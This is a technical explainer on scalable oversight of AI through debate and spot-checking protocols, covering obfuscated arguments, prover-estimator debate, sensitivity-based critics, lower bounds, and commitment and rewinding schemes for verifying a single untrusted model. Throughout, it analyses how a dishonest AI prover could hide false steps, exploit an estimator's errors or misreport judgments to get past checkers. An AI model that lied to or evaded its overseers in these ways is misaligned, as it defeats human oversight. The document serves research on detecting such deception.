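Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, and finding one is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can pick some X and argue that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number.

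Suppose the dishonest debater instead makes ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller prime, and claims of each one that it doesn't contain the prime. Nine of the ten claims are true, so a critic who has to challenge one at random will lose nine times in ten. If the critic happens to pick the false claim, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. Reaching a single number takes roughly 300 picks, so the critic has about a 1 in 10<sup>300</sup> chance of finding the factor by guessing.

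The judge can't side with a critic just for saying "there must be an error somewhere", because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, so a judge who sees only one branch usually can't tell it from a correct one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring trick would fool a judge in practice, because the honest side could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The honest ones were also long, with about 30 claims in each of two examples before the debaters had expanded half the tree. At the bottom of the tree, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side.

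A dishonest debater can build an argument on a false premise without knowing which premise is false. Barnes and Christiano describe how. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this with new subclaims. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so at least one is almost certainly false.

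They conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. They add that with enough compute to check that many steps, both debaters could write out their arguments and have a trained checker read them. For long arguments that a few flaws can make wrong, obfuscation therefore removes debate's advantage over exhaustive verification. It also weakens the theoretical case made for debate in 2018. With debaters of realistic ability, debate can solve only about the problems in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a fast, randomized checker can verify.

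### Stating doubt instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the critic with an estimator and the defender with a prover. The prover splits the claims and chooses which branch to follow.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
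3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The prover scores points by catching the estimator in an inconsistency. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 20% chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. A prover that said "too low" gains 0.6 times the stake for that round, and one that said "too high" loses the same amount. In the last round, the human verdict takes the place of the implied probability. On average, the prover's score in each round is

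s × a × (v − p),

where s is the stake, p is the estimator's earlier probability, v is the probability implied by the subclaims or the human verdict, and a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives the opposite score.

The prover also gets an initial reward, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with its answer. The stakes then grow each round by a factor that depends on how stable the argument is.

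### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors in the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims cause only a limited error in its probability for the main claim. The number ρ sets this limit. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most e, the main claim's probability can be off by at most ρ × e.

Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 12 papers support it, and 8 do. The claim fails if at least two of the eight are wrong. The estimator could group the eight into four pairs and say that each pair has a 1% chance of being wrong together, with never more than one pair wrong. Each paper then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the main claim has a 4% chance. No other way of giving each paper a 1% chance of being wrong makes the main claim more likely to fail, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all of its 10 subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because the estimator can say that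 at most one is false and give each a 1% chance of being false, which gives the claim a 10% chance of being false.

The first version of the main theorem, from June 2025, contained an error at this point. It measured the estimator's mistakes by conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. In the example with pairs, once one paper turns out to be wrong, the estimator is certain that its partner is wrong too. Measured this way, that is a large mistake, and the prover should be able to exploit it. But this happens only 1% of the time for any given pair, so the prover can't rely on it. The corrected version of July 23, 2026 uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. By that measure, the estimator is off by only one percentage point on each paper.

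The correction makes the result less attractive. The first version assumed arguments in which the main claim's error was smaller than the largest subclaim error. With marginal probabilities, ρ is never below 1 for an argument that can fail, and even a fairly robust vote has a ρ of 4. An estimator can therefore hide a large error in the main claim behind several smaller errors in the subclaims, and the stakes have to grow fast enough to make up for this.

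### Why an honest prover wins

Suppose a true claim has an argument with ρ = 4 at every split. The estimator first gives the prover up to 1 point, and the stakes in the following rounds are 4, 16 and 64 points. An honest estimator assigns the claim a probability of 100% and gives the prover 1 point. A dishonest one assigns it 20% and gives the prover 0.8 points less.

If the dishonest estimator gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict the 20%. To stay consistent, it must understate at least one true subclaim by 20 percentage points or more, because stability limits the combined effect of smaller errors. The prover picks that subclaim and splits it. The estimator can stay consistent again by understating one of the new subclaims by at least five points, but a person then judges that subclaim and finds it true.

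| Where the estimator's error comes to light | Stake | Remaining error | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Second split | 16 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Human verdict | 64 | 0.05 | 3.2 |

The estimator loses at least 3.2 points to save 0.8, even if it corrects itself gradually over several rounds, so its best strategy against an honest prover is to tell the truth. This holds however much computing power the estimator has, but the prover must know the right answer to every subclaim it raises.

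### Why a lying prover gains nothing

Now suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator runs the primality test and assigns the claim a probability of 0%, so the prover gets no opening reward. The prover then offers its ten ranges. The estimator replies that exactly one range contains the factor and that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with 0% for the main claim, so the prover gains nothing from the first split.

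The prover then picks a range and has to say whether 90% is too low or too high. If it says "too low" and the truth is revealed, it gains 0.1 times the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 times the stake the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the factor is.

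*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing code written as one giant function. The code probably has many bugs, though possibly neither the author nor the reviewer knows where they are. The reviewer can still refuse to trust the code.

In the proof for the general case, whenever the prover can predict the direction of the estimator's errors better than chance, the estimator can use the same prediction to correct its probabilities. After a limited number of corrections, the prover cannot tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, so its guesses about their errors earn it almost no reward on average.

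However, nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It shows only that a good estimator of moderate size exists, and training would have to find it some other way. The size is guaranteed to be moderate only when each claim is split into few subclaims, because the bound on it grows at least as fast as 4<sup>q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. 4<sup>q</sup> is about 17 million for the 12 papers and over a trillion for 20.

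The reward for honesty is also small compared with the stakes later in the debate. An honest prover can get the full opening reward, while a lying one averages close to zero. With ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, the final stake is 4,096 times the opening reward. Training would have to detect the advantage of honesty among much larger random gains and losses.

### When stability or equal knowledge fails

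Without stability, the protocol can reject true claims. Suppose the argument above needed all ten subclaims at every split, while the stakes still grew by a factor of 4. The estimator could assign a probability of 20% to the true main claim, understate each subclaim by 8 percentage points, and understate each subclaim below that by 0.8 percentage points. It would then lose 64 × 0.008, or about 0.5 points, from the human verdict, which is less than the 0.8 points it saved by understating the main claim. An honest prover would end up with about 0.7 points instead of 1, and more levels would lower that score further.

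A lying prover doesn't benefit from an unstable argument, because the proof that its gains average zero doesn't assume stability. Instability leads to false rejections but not to false acceptances. If a trained prover's average reward falls short of what an honest prover should earn, developers know not to rely on its answers.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each point with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But if three studies used the same faulty dataset, the vote would count one mistake three times and could make a false claim look well supported. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so using this method safely requires some other reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

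The guarantee against lying also depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows. A prover that had made its own hard number by multiplying two primes would know which range to pick, so it could say "too high" and collect 0.9 times the stake every time. When a commenter raised this kind of case, Irving replied that the two AIs should be the same model or very similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. Irving wrote that the guarantee would not hold with a stronger or very different prover.

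Even with equal knowledge, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a prover might still lie successfully about particular ones. Li and colleagues also point out that the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, possibly in a complicated way. The estimator therefore has to keep adapting as the prover changes during training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

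### Barnes's objection

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title, which describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Barnes objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020.

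Part of the disagreement is about what the problem was. Jacob Pfau, a debate researcher, suggested that many people should change their minds on learning that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that it had always been a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject long, correct ones. Barnes wants a protocol that distinguishes the cases where the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw if there were one, as with the proof that a primality test works.

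Irving replied that the protocol requires stability, compactness and A-provability, the paper's term for the prover being able to correctly answer every subclaim itself. Compactness limits how large the argument can be. Barnes had noted that it trades off against stability, since backing up every point with more evidence makes an argument more robust but also longer. Without A-provability, Irving pointed out, stability would be easy to get. Mathematicians can rewrite a computation so that a single error shows up in many places, which provides plenty of independent evidence, but the prover may be unable to answer the questions that the rewriting produces.

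This clarifies the theorem but doesn't remove Barnes's objection. The corrected definition allows arguments in which every step must hold, but ρ then equals the number of steps, so a 1,000-step chain would need stakes that grow a thousandfold at each split. The protocol is better suited to questions that depend on weighing evidence. Medical meta-analyses, for example, often test stability directly by dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. A mathematical proof would fail that test at every step, so a line-by-line checker is a more natural choice for proofs.

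Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks questions without them are easy to find but may be rare, and gives the example of translation by a model that has learned two languages without paired examples. The model might know the right translation but have no compact argument for it that a person could follow. Pfau proposed testing the idea on questions such as whether a particular textbook, which only the debaters can see, uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like.

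### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full attempt to train models with this protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, and each final claim was judged by a majority vote over several checks.

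Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. After every iteration, the researchers adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. (Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.) They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

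Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, though perhaps within a narrower range than without training, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving estimates close to 50% even though it was given the passage.

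The paper describes two trained baselines, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim, but reports no scores for either. It compares the trained prover and estimator only with their untrained versions, on 300 held-out questions. Some of the untrained estimator's apparently perfect Brier scores came from debates in which it hadn't given a valid probability.

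Guan and Hou diagnose an "incentive–optimization mismatch". The theory shows that honesty is the best strategy once both sides play well, but not that reinforcement learning will teach them to play well. They describe a vicious circle in which incoherent subclaims make verdicts unreliable, so the estimator has more trouble learning and gives the prover less to learn from. They say the failure doesn't refute the protocol, but they call it structural and not a result of scale.

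The experiment can't support that last claim. With an update every fifth iteration, the small prover had at most 20 updates, and the flat KL divergence suggests that they barely changed it. This also makes the abstract's statement that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses hard to accept, because a prover that has barely changed hasn't converged. Google DeepMind has had more success training with debate, so the failure is also weak evidence about debate training in general.

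The setup left out most of the protocol's interesting features. The debates were shallow, none of them contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the judges were far more capable than the debaters. The verdict on the final claim also determined the labels for the claims above it, even though a true subclaim doesn't make the claim above it true. Off-topic subclaims probably made many of those labels wrong. The experiment does show that a model must be able to break a question into relevant parts before it can learn anything from the scoring rule, and that very small models can't do this reliably with long texts.

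Guan and Hou propose starting with final claims that a program can check exactly, then training the estimator alone, and testing hidden flaws only once joint training is stable. The factoring example would suit that plan. Researchers could give both models numbers that are products of two primes and too large for the models to factor, keep the factors secret, and reward the prover for defending the claim that each number is prime. A well-trained estimator would spread its doubt according to where the factor is likely to be, and the prover's average gain would stay near zero. If the gain rose during training, the prover would have found a pattern in the estimator's errors.

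## The 2026 sensitivity result: when debate costs less than checking everything

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to learn accurate probabilities and keep adapting to the prover. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Its critic works out where a lie could be and picks one of those places at random, without needing to estimate probabilities or know which subclaims are false. Because the odds of each pick are known, the researchers could calculate how many debates it takes to expose a false claim and compare that with the work of checking every part of the argument.

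### The protocol

The defender answers the question, and the debate then moves down the decomposition tree. At each level:

1. The defender splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false.
2. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, combines these answers. If the result differs from what the defender said about the claim, the defender loses at once.
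3. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit fixed in advance, the defender loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

At the bottom of the tree, a person judges a single claim. The defender wins if the person agrees with its answer.

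An honest defender always wins if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument stays within the limit. If the main claim is false, an honest critic has a known minimum chance of winning each debate, whatever the defender does, and repeating the debate raises its overall chance. These guarantees hold for each question, not only on average. The critic's best strategy also stays the same when the defender changes. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test it.

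### 66 papers out of 99

In the paper's example, an AI has carried out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Under the agreed rule, the claim is true if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says 66 support the claim.

A majority is 50 papers, so if the claim is false, at most 49 support it and the defender must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of exposing the lie. It can ignore the other 33 papers, because a mistake about those could only have hidden extra support. Ten random checks would expose the lie about 95% of the time, even if the critic hadn't read any of the papers beforehand.

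If the defender says that 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper makes that statement false. Checking one paper at random may then expose the lie only one time in 50, and the critic has to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers said to support the claim | Misreported papers needed if it is false | Minimum chance that one pick exposes the lie | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
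| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

### Fractional block sensitivity

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is the same number as the stability limit in prover-estimator debate. The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A "sensitive block" is a set of subclaims where reversing every answer would reverse the main claim. Any 17 of the 66 papers form such a block.

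Ordinary block sensitivity, as *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines it, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that have no members in common. Three groups of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 left over, so the block sensitivity is 3. The fractional version allows blocks to overlap and gives each block B a weight w<sub>B</sub>:

ρ = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>B∋i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

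Under the second condition, the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. Giving every possible group of 17 papers the same weight brings the total across all blocks to 66/17, or about 3.88.

This number measures how hard a defender can make it for the critic to find a misreported paper. If the defender picks 17 of the 66 papers at random and misreports them, the critic has a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 3.88, of finding a misreported one, whichever paper it checks.

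A problem of this kind, a linear program, has a "dual" problem with the same solution value. In this case, the dual gives a weight t<sub>i</sub> to each subclaim:

ρ = min Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing in as many blocks as possible and hitting every block with as little weight as possible. The critic should sample using the weights from the second problem, picking subclaim i with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ, where t<sub>i</sub> is its weight and ρ is the total weight. If the main claim is false, the misreported subclaims form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would reverse the result. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least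 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero.

The weights can be unequal. For example, to stop the defender from leaving unfavorable papers off the list, the rule could add a hundredth subclaim, that the list is complete, and require it to be true. This subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 4.88. The critic should now check the list about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. One pick then has at least a 20% chance of exposing the lie, whether it is about the list or the papers. A critic that chose evenly among the 67 subclaims would check the list only 1.5% of the time.

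Majority votes are easy to analyze because every paper counts equally. With an irregular rule and 99 subclaims, finding the right weights might take too much computation, so the debaters would have to use fairly simple rules.

### The cost at depth d

If the main claim is false, then with probability at least 1/ρ the critic moves to a subclaim that the defender has misreported. The same holds at each level, so after d levels the judge sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. For a question of length n, about ρ<sup>d</sup> log n debates make the chance of missing the lie negligible. If each claim has q subclaims, a person checking the whole tree would have to judge q<sup>d</sup> bottom claims. With 99 subclaims per claim, three levels and ρ rounded up to 4, that means about 64 log n debates, compared with 970,299 claims to check.

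The log factor matters in practice, because 64 debates expose a false claim about 63% of the time and 99% reliability takes 293 debates. At two minutes per bottom claim, the judge would need about 10 hours for 293 debates and more than 32,000 hours for the full tree. Li and colleagues also assume that a person can easily verify that each set of subclaims, combined by the rule, settles the claim above it. The 293 debates could require as many as 879 of these checks.

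The paper points out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human query for the same tree. But the AIs in that protocol have to work through the entire argument, so the new protocol's advantage is that its AIs have less to do.

| Way of checking | Bottom claims a person judges | Subclaims written out |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | 970,299 | 980,199 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 980,199 |
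| The new protocol, 293 debates | 293 | At most 87,021 |

These figures assume that the judge and the honest defender never make mistakes. A lying defender might lose only one debate in 64, or 1.6%. If the judge is wrong about 2% of bottom claims at random, an honest defender will lose about 6 of the 293 debates, so a single loss doesn't prove that the defender lied. Having several other people judge the bottom claim in each lost debate would remove most of these errors with little extra work, provided they don't all make the same mistake. The defender's own mistakes are harder to deal with. Misreporting one of the 66 papers doesn't make the main claim false, but the defender loses any debate that exposes the mistake.

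A value of 4 at all three levels is also optimistic. A majority of papers might be enough to settle whether an assumption is justified, but a single paper is usually correct only if its data, calculations and reasoning are all sound.

### When every step must hold

Suppose a proof has q steps and all of them must be correct. One false step is enough to refute it, so each step is a sensitive block by itself. Every t<sub>i</sub> must therefore be at least 1, and setting them all to 1 satisfies every condition, so ρ = q. Picking a step at random is a best strategy for the critic, and ρ<sup>d</sup> equals q<sup>d</sup>.

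The protocol then saves nothing over full search and can take more work, because random debates often revisit the same claims. With 99 steps per split and three levels, 99% reliability takes about 4.5 million debates, while judging each of the 970,299 bottom claims once is certain to find the flaw. The earlier example of a claim with 10,000 parts has the same structure, with ρ = 10 at each of four levels.

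Changing the sensitivity limit doesn't help. An honest defender of a correct 99-step proof loses at the first split if the limit is 4, while a limit of 99 allows the proof but makes checking it take as much work as a full search. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less sensitive by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but these changes only protect against occasional wrong answers and don't make one false step among 99 easier to find.

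Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying that human judgments are too imprecise to support such sensitive arguments. The doubly-efficient debate paper defended its own limit in much the same way. Mathematical steps don't have to depend on human judgment, though, and in the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the less precise ones.

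This could work well because the sensitivities of different levels multiply. Suppose the top of the tree is a majority of 66 out of 99 papers. Each paper depends on 10 steps, each step depends on 10 smaller ones, and all of these steps must hold. The full tree has 9,900 bottom claims, and the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in 388 (3.88 × 10 × 10). If a program could check everything inside the papers, the chance would rise to 1 in 3.88.

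A fragile conclusion can have low sensitivity. If it rests on one laboratory test, its ρ is 1, because the critic knows exactly where to look. ρ also depends on the defender's answers, not only on the rule. If the defender says that a 99-step proof is wrong, and that step 57 is false and all the other steps are correct, ρ is again 1. Defending a refutation can therefore take little work even when defending the proof takes a lot.

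The sensitivity limit also defeats the factoring trick. The dishonest argument needs all ten statements about the ranges to be true, so its sensitivity is 10. With a limit of 4, the critic wins without looking for a factor.

An honest defender of a real prime can make a better argument. The standard fast test checks a number using a second number, called a base. If the first number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible bases will show that. The debaters could draw 100 bases at random and agree to call the number prime if more than half of them don't show otherwise. If the number isn't prime but the defender claims that none of the 100 bases shows this, at least 50 of those 100 claims are almost certainly false. Checking one at random then exposes the lie at least half the time, so ρ is only 2.

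### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no protocol can do much better. They treat the honest critic and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole decomposition tree and can question the defender without limit. The proof counts only how many bottom claims the checker submits to human judgment.

Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are d levels, and the checker asks about m bottom claims. Then changing some of the human answers can reverse the main claim while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. To give the right verdict 99% of the time both before and after that change, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>d</sup> queries. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 queries, compared with 293 for the protocol.

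The proof considers how often the checker queries each bottom claim. Because the checker makes only m queries across the whole tree, at least one sensitive block has a probability of at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup> of being queried. If all the flaws are in that block, the checker usually gets the same answers it would have gotten if the main claim were true.

The bound counts the critic's predictions of human judgments as queries, so it limits the combined work of critic and judge. It doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, because a powerful critic can still save almost all of the judge's time.

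It also applies to a particular decomposition tree, so a defender can reduce the checking required by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim, as with the prime number. The bottom claims must be distinct questions, too. If all 99 steps of a proof apply the same lemma in the same way, one judgment about the lemma settles them all.

### A critic that knows where to look

The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box. The checker can find out whether a person would accept a bottom claim only by asking, and the answer gives no information about any other claim. But mathematicians reading a proof spend more time on the parts that look suspect, such as an unusually short argument for a hard lemma or a theorem whose conditions the author hasn't checked.

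Even partial insight greatly improves a critic's chance of finding the flaw. If it can narrow each set of 99 steps to 10 that always include the false one, its chance at three levels rises from 1 in 970,299 to 1 in 1,000. If it knows which step is false, one debate is enough. The 2018 debate proposal assumed a critic with this knowledge. In their paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when debaters have unlimited computing power, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. They leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

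The quick discovery of problems in Masullo's draft suggests that critics have useful insight into real proofs, but Masullo wasn't trying to hide the errors. A defender trained to win debates could learn to put flaws where critics are least likely to look, and in an obfuscated argument the critic has no useful clues.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways past the barrier. One is to use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the defender, though they don't have a protocol that does this. The other is to open the black box. Existing protocols do this for ordinary computations by rewriting the program as polynomials and testing them at random points. Applying these methods to human judgment would require something like the code that produces it, which they consider implausible. A model trained to predict people's judgments has code, but a proof about that model would only establish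 what it predicts.

In the meantime, a critic can combine its own judgment with the lottery by tossing a coin before each debate to decide which to follow. If its judgment is good, it will expose most lies within a few debates. Even if its judgment is worthless, the lottery still guarantees at least half the original chance of exposing a lie in each debate, so the critic needs about twice as many debates for the same reliability.

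## Spot-checking a single AI: proofs that need no opponent

A critic that picks subclaims at random needs no insight into the argument, so the judge could pick them instead and do without the critic. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published protocols that use only one AI, the prover, and don't require anyone to trust it. A computer program, the verifier, sends questions to the prover and a few questions to a person. Unlike the checkers in earlier sections, the verifier is not a trained model that reads the argument for errors.

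Debate assumes that the AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The second assumption is the greater concern, because a developer who suspects that a model is deceptive can't assume that a copy of it will expose the deception.

### Why some answers can't be spot-checked

Suppose an AI has examined 10,000 of a company's contracts and reports that none of them contains an illegal term. A lawyer who can judge a contract in two minutes would need about 333 hours to check them all. If exactly one contract contains an illegal term, a lawyer who reads half of them has a 50% chance of missing it.

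A cleverer protocol can't fix this in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for "random oracle model"), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study computations that query a random function, whose answers give no information about one another. They prove that for some t-step computations, no verifier can check the result with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if it only has to catch cheaters with limited computing power. The intuition, from Chen and colleagues, is that if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

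If a computation involves no outside judgment, known protocols can check t steps of it in time that grows as a power of log t. These protocols don't carry over to computations that rely on human judgment, because human judgment has no code to inspect. Human judgments aren't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular tasks, but a shortcut would have to exploit a pattern in the judgments or in how the result depends on them.

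Chen and colleagues try both. If the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a lie about any answer would make the claimed polynomial wrong almost everywhere. This could work for a database, which a program can convert into such a polynomial. It doesn't suit human judgment, because the verifier would need answers at points that don't correspond to any question a person could understand. For people, the more promising approach is to restrict how the result depends on their judgments.

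### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human judgments change. Suppose the question is whether more than 20% of the contracts contain an unfair term, and 25% do. To make the answer come out as no, the AI has to misreport at least 500 contracts, or 5%. If a fraction ε of the answers is false, the chance that t random checks miss them all is about

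(1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>,

and 0.95<sup>90</sup> is about 1%. So 90 checks, or three hours of a lawyer's time, expose the lie 99% of the time. They would work just as well with 10 million contracts. But if one contract in 10,000 is illegal, 90 checks find it only 0.9% of the time, and a 99% chance of finding it takes 9,900 checks.

The verifier needs to know ε to decide how many checks to make, but ε depends on the true judgments. If only 20.1% of the contracts were unfair, the AI could reverse the answer by misreporting 10 of them. For a simple count, the verifier can require a margin, such as accepting "no" only if the AI's record shows at most 15% unfair contracts. If the true share is above 20%, such a record must contain more than 500 false entries. However, an honest AI then can't get a "no" accepted when the true share is between 15% and 20%. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic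 gets similar information by computing the fractional block sensitivity from the defender's answers.

Asking several people each question, as Chen and colleagues suggest, doesn't help against a well-placed lie. If a proof has 1,000 essential steps and 101 people judge each one, a prover can hide one false step by misreporting 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%. Exposing this 99% of the time takes roughly 9,000 random checks, while one person could judge every step with 1,000 questions.

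### Holding the AI to one set of answers

The sampling argument assumes that the AI fixed its answers before the verifier chose which ones to check. Otherwise it could answer truthfully about whichever contracts the verifier picks and still lie about the total. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols prevents this as follows:

1. The AI works through the whole procedure and lists every question for human judgment, with the answer.
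2. It runs each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this until only one is left, and sends that one to the verifier.
3. Using a standard cryptographic protocol, it proves that the list behind the fingerprint contains the questions the procedure would ask, given those answers, and leads to the reported result.
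4. The verifier picks entries at random. For each one, the AI reveals the entry and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one, which number 14 for a list of 10,000.
5. A person answers the sampled questions, and the verifier rejects the result if any answer differs from the AI's.

The AI can't change an entry after seeing the sample, because the final fingerprint would no longer match. It can't report a total that its entries don't support, because the proof in step 3 would fail. To get a false result past both checks, it has to include many false entries, and the random sample will probably contain one.

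The protection assumes that the AI can't find two entries with the same fingerprint. Overseers may not want to rely on such an assumption when the AI is better at mathematics than they are. AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis if correct. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. Hash functions rest on different assumptions, but Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* as a reason to avoid depending on unproven assumptions.

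Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography. The AI sends a checksum of its list, long enough that two different lists can't share a checksum if both are close to the list the verifier is testing. But the checksum's length and the verifier's computing time both grow with the number of judgments.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In an investigation, a person might first judge from emails which department looks suspicious, and later questions would be about that department's invoices. A dishonest AI could substitute a harmless department's invoices and answer truthfully about them. A verifier that checked only the answers would find nothing wrong, so it also has to check that the procedure would have asked those questions.

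When every question comes straight from the input, an ordinary proof can establish this because no human judgment is involved. When questions depend on earlier answers, the checksum version works backward. The verifier samples the last round of questions, and the AI proves that they follow from its earlier answers. To test that proof, the verifier samples some of those answers, whose questions need their own proof. This continues back to the first round, whose questions depend only on the input.

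The method would fail without checksums, which restrict the AI to a single list of answers. One changed answer about the emails can lead to a different department, and so to different later questions, even if the final result is robust to such changes. Without checksums, each proof would show only that some list close to the right one leads to the sampled questions, and a dishonest AI could use a different list each time.

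Robustness is also harder to achieve in this setting, because changing an early answer may change every question that depends on it, and the final result must still be the same. An investigation whose result depends on one choice of department isn't robust, even if it later involves 10,000 judgments about invoices.

### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues avoid both fingerprints and checksums by relying on the overseer's control of the computer that runs the AI. The verifier can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI doesn't remember the first question, so its second answer can't depend on it.

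In this protocol, the AI carries out the procedure and records every question, answer and intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places. The verifier then saves the AI's state and requests a few symbols of the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each request. It uses these symbols to test whether the record follows the procedure and leads to the reported result. It also recovers a random sample of questions and answers for a person to check. The full protocol repeats the saving and restoring over several rounds.

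An AI gains nothing by skipping the step of writing a record. From the saved state, it would give a fixed reply to each possible request, so its replies together form a record. If that record contains errors in the procedure, the tests will probably detect them. If it follows the procedure but leads to a false result, more than a fraction ε of its human judgments must be wrong.

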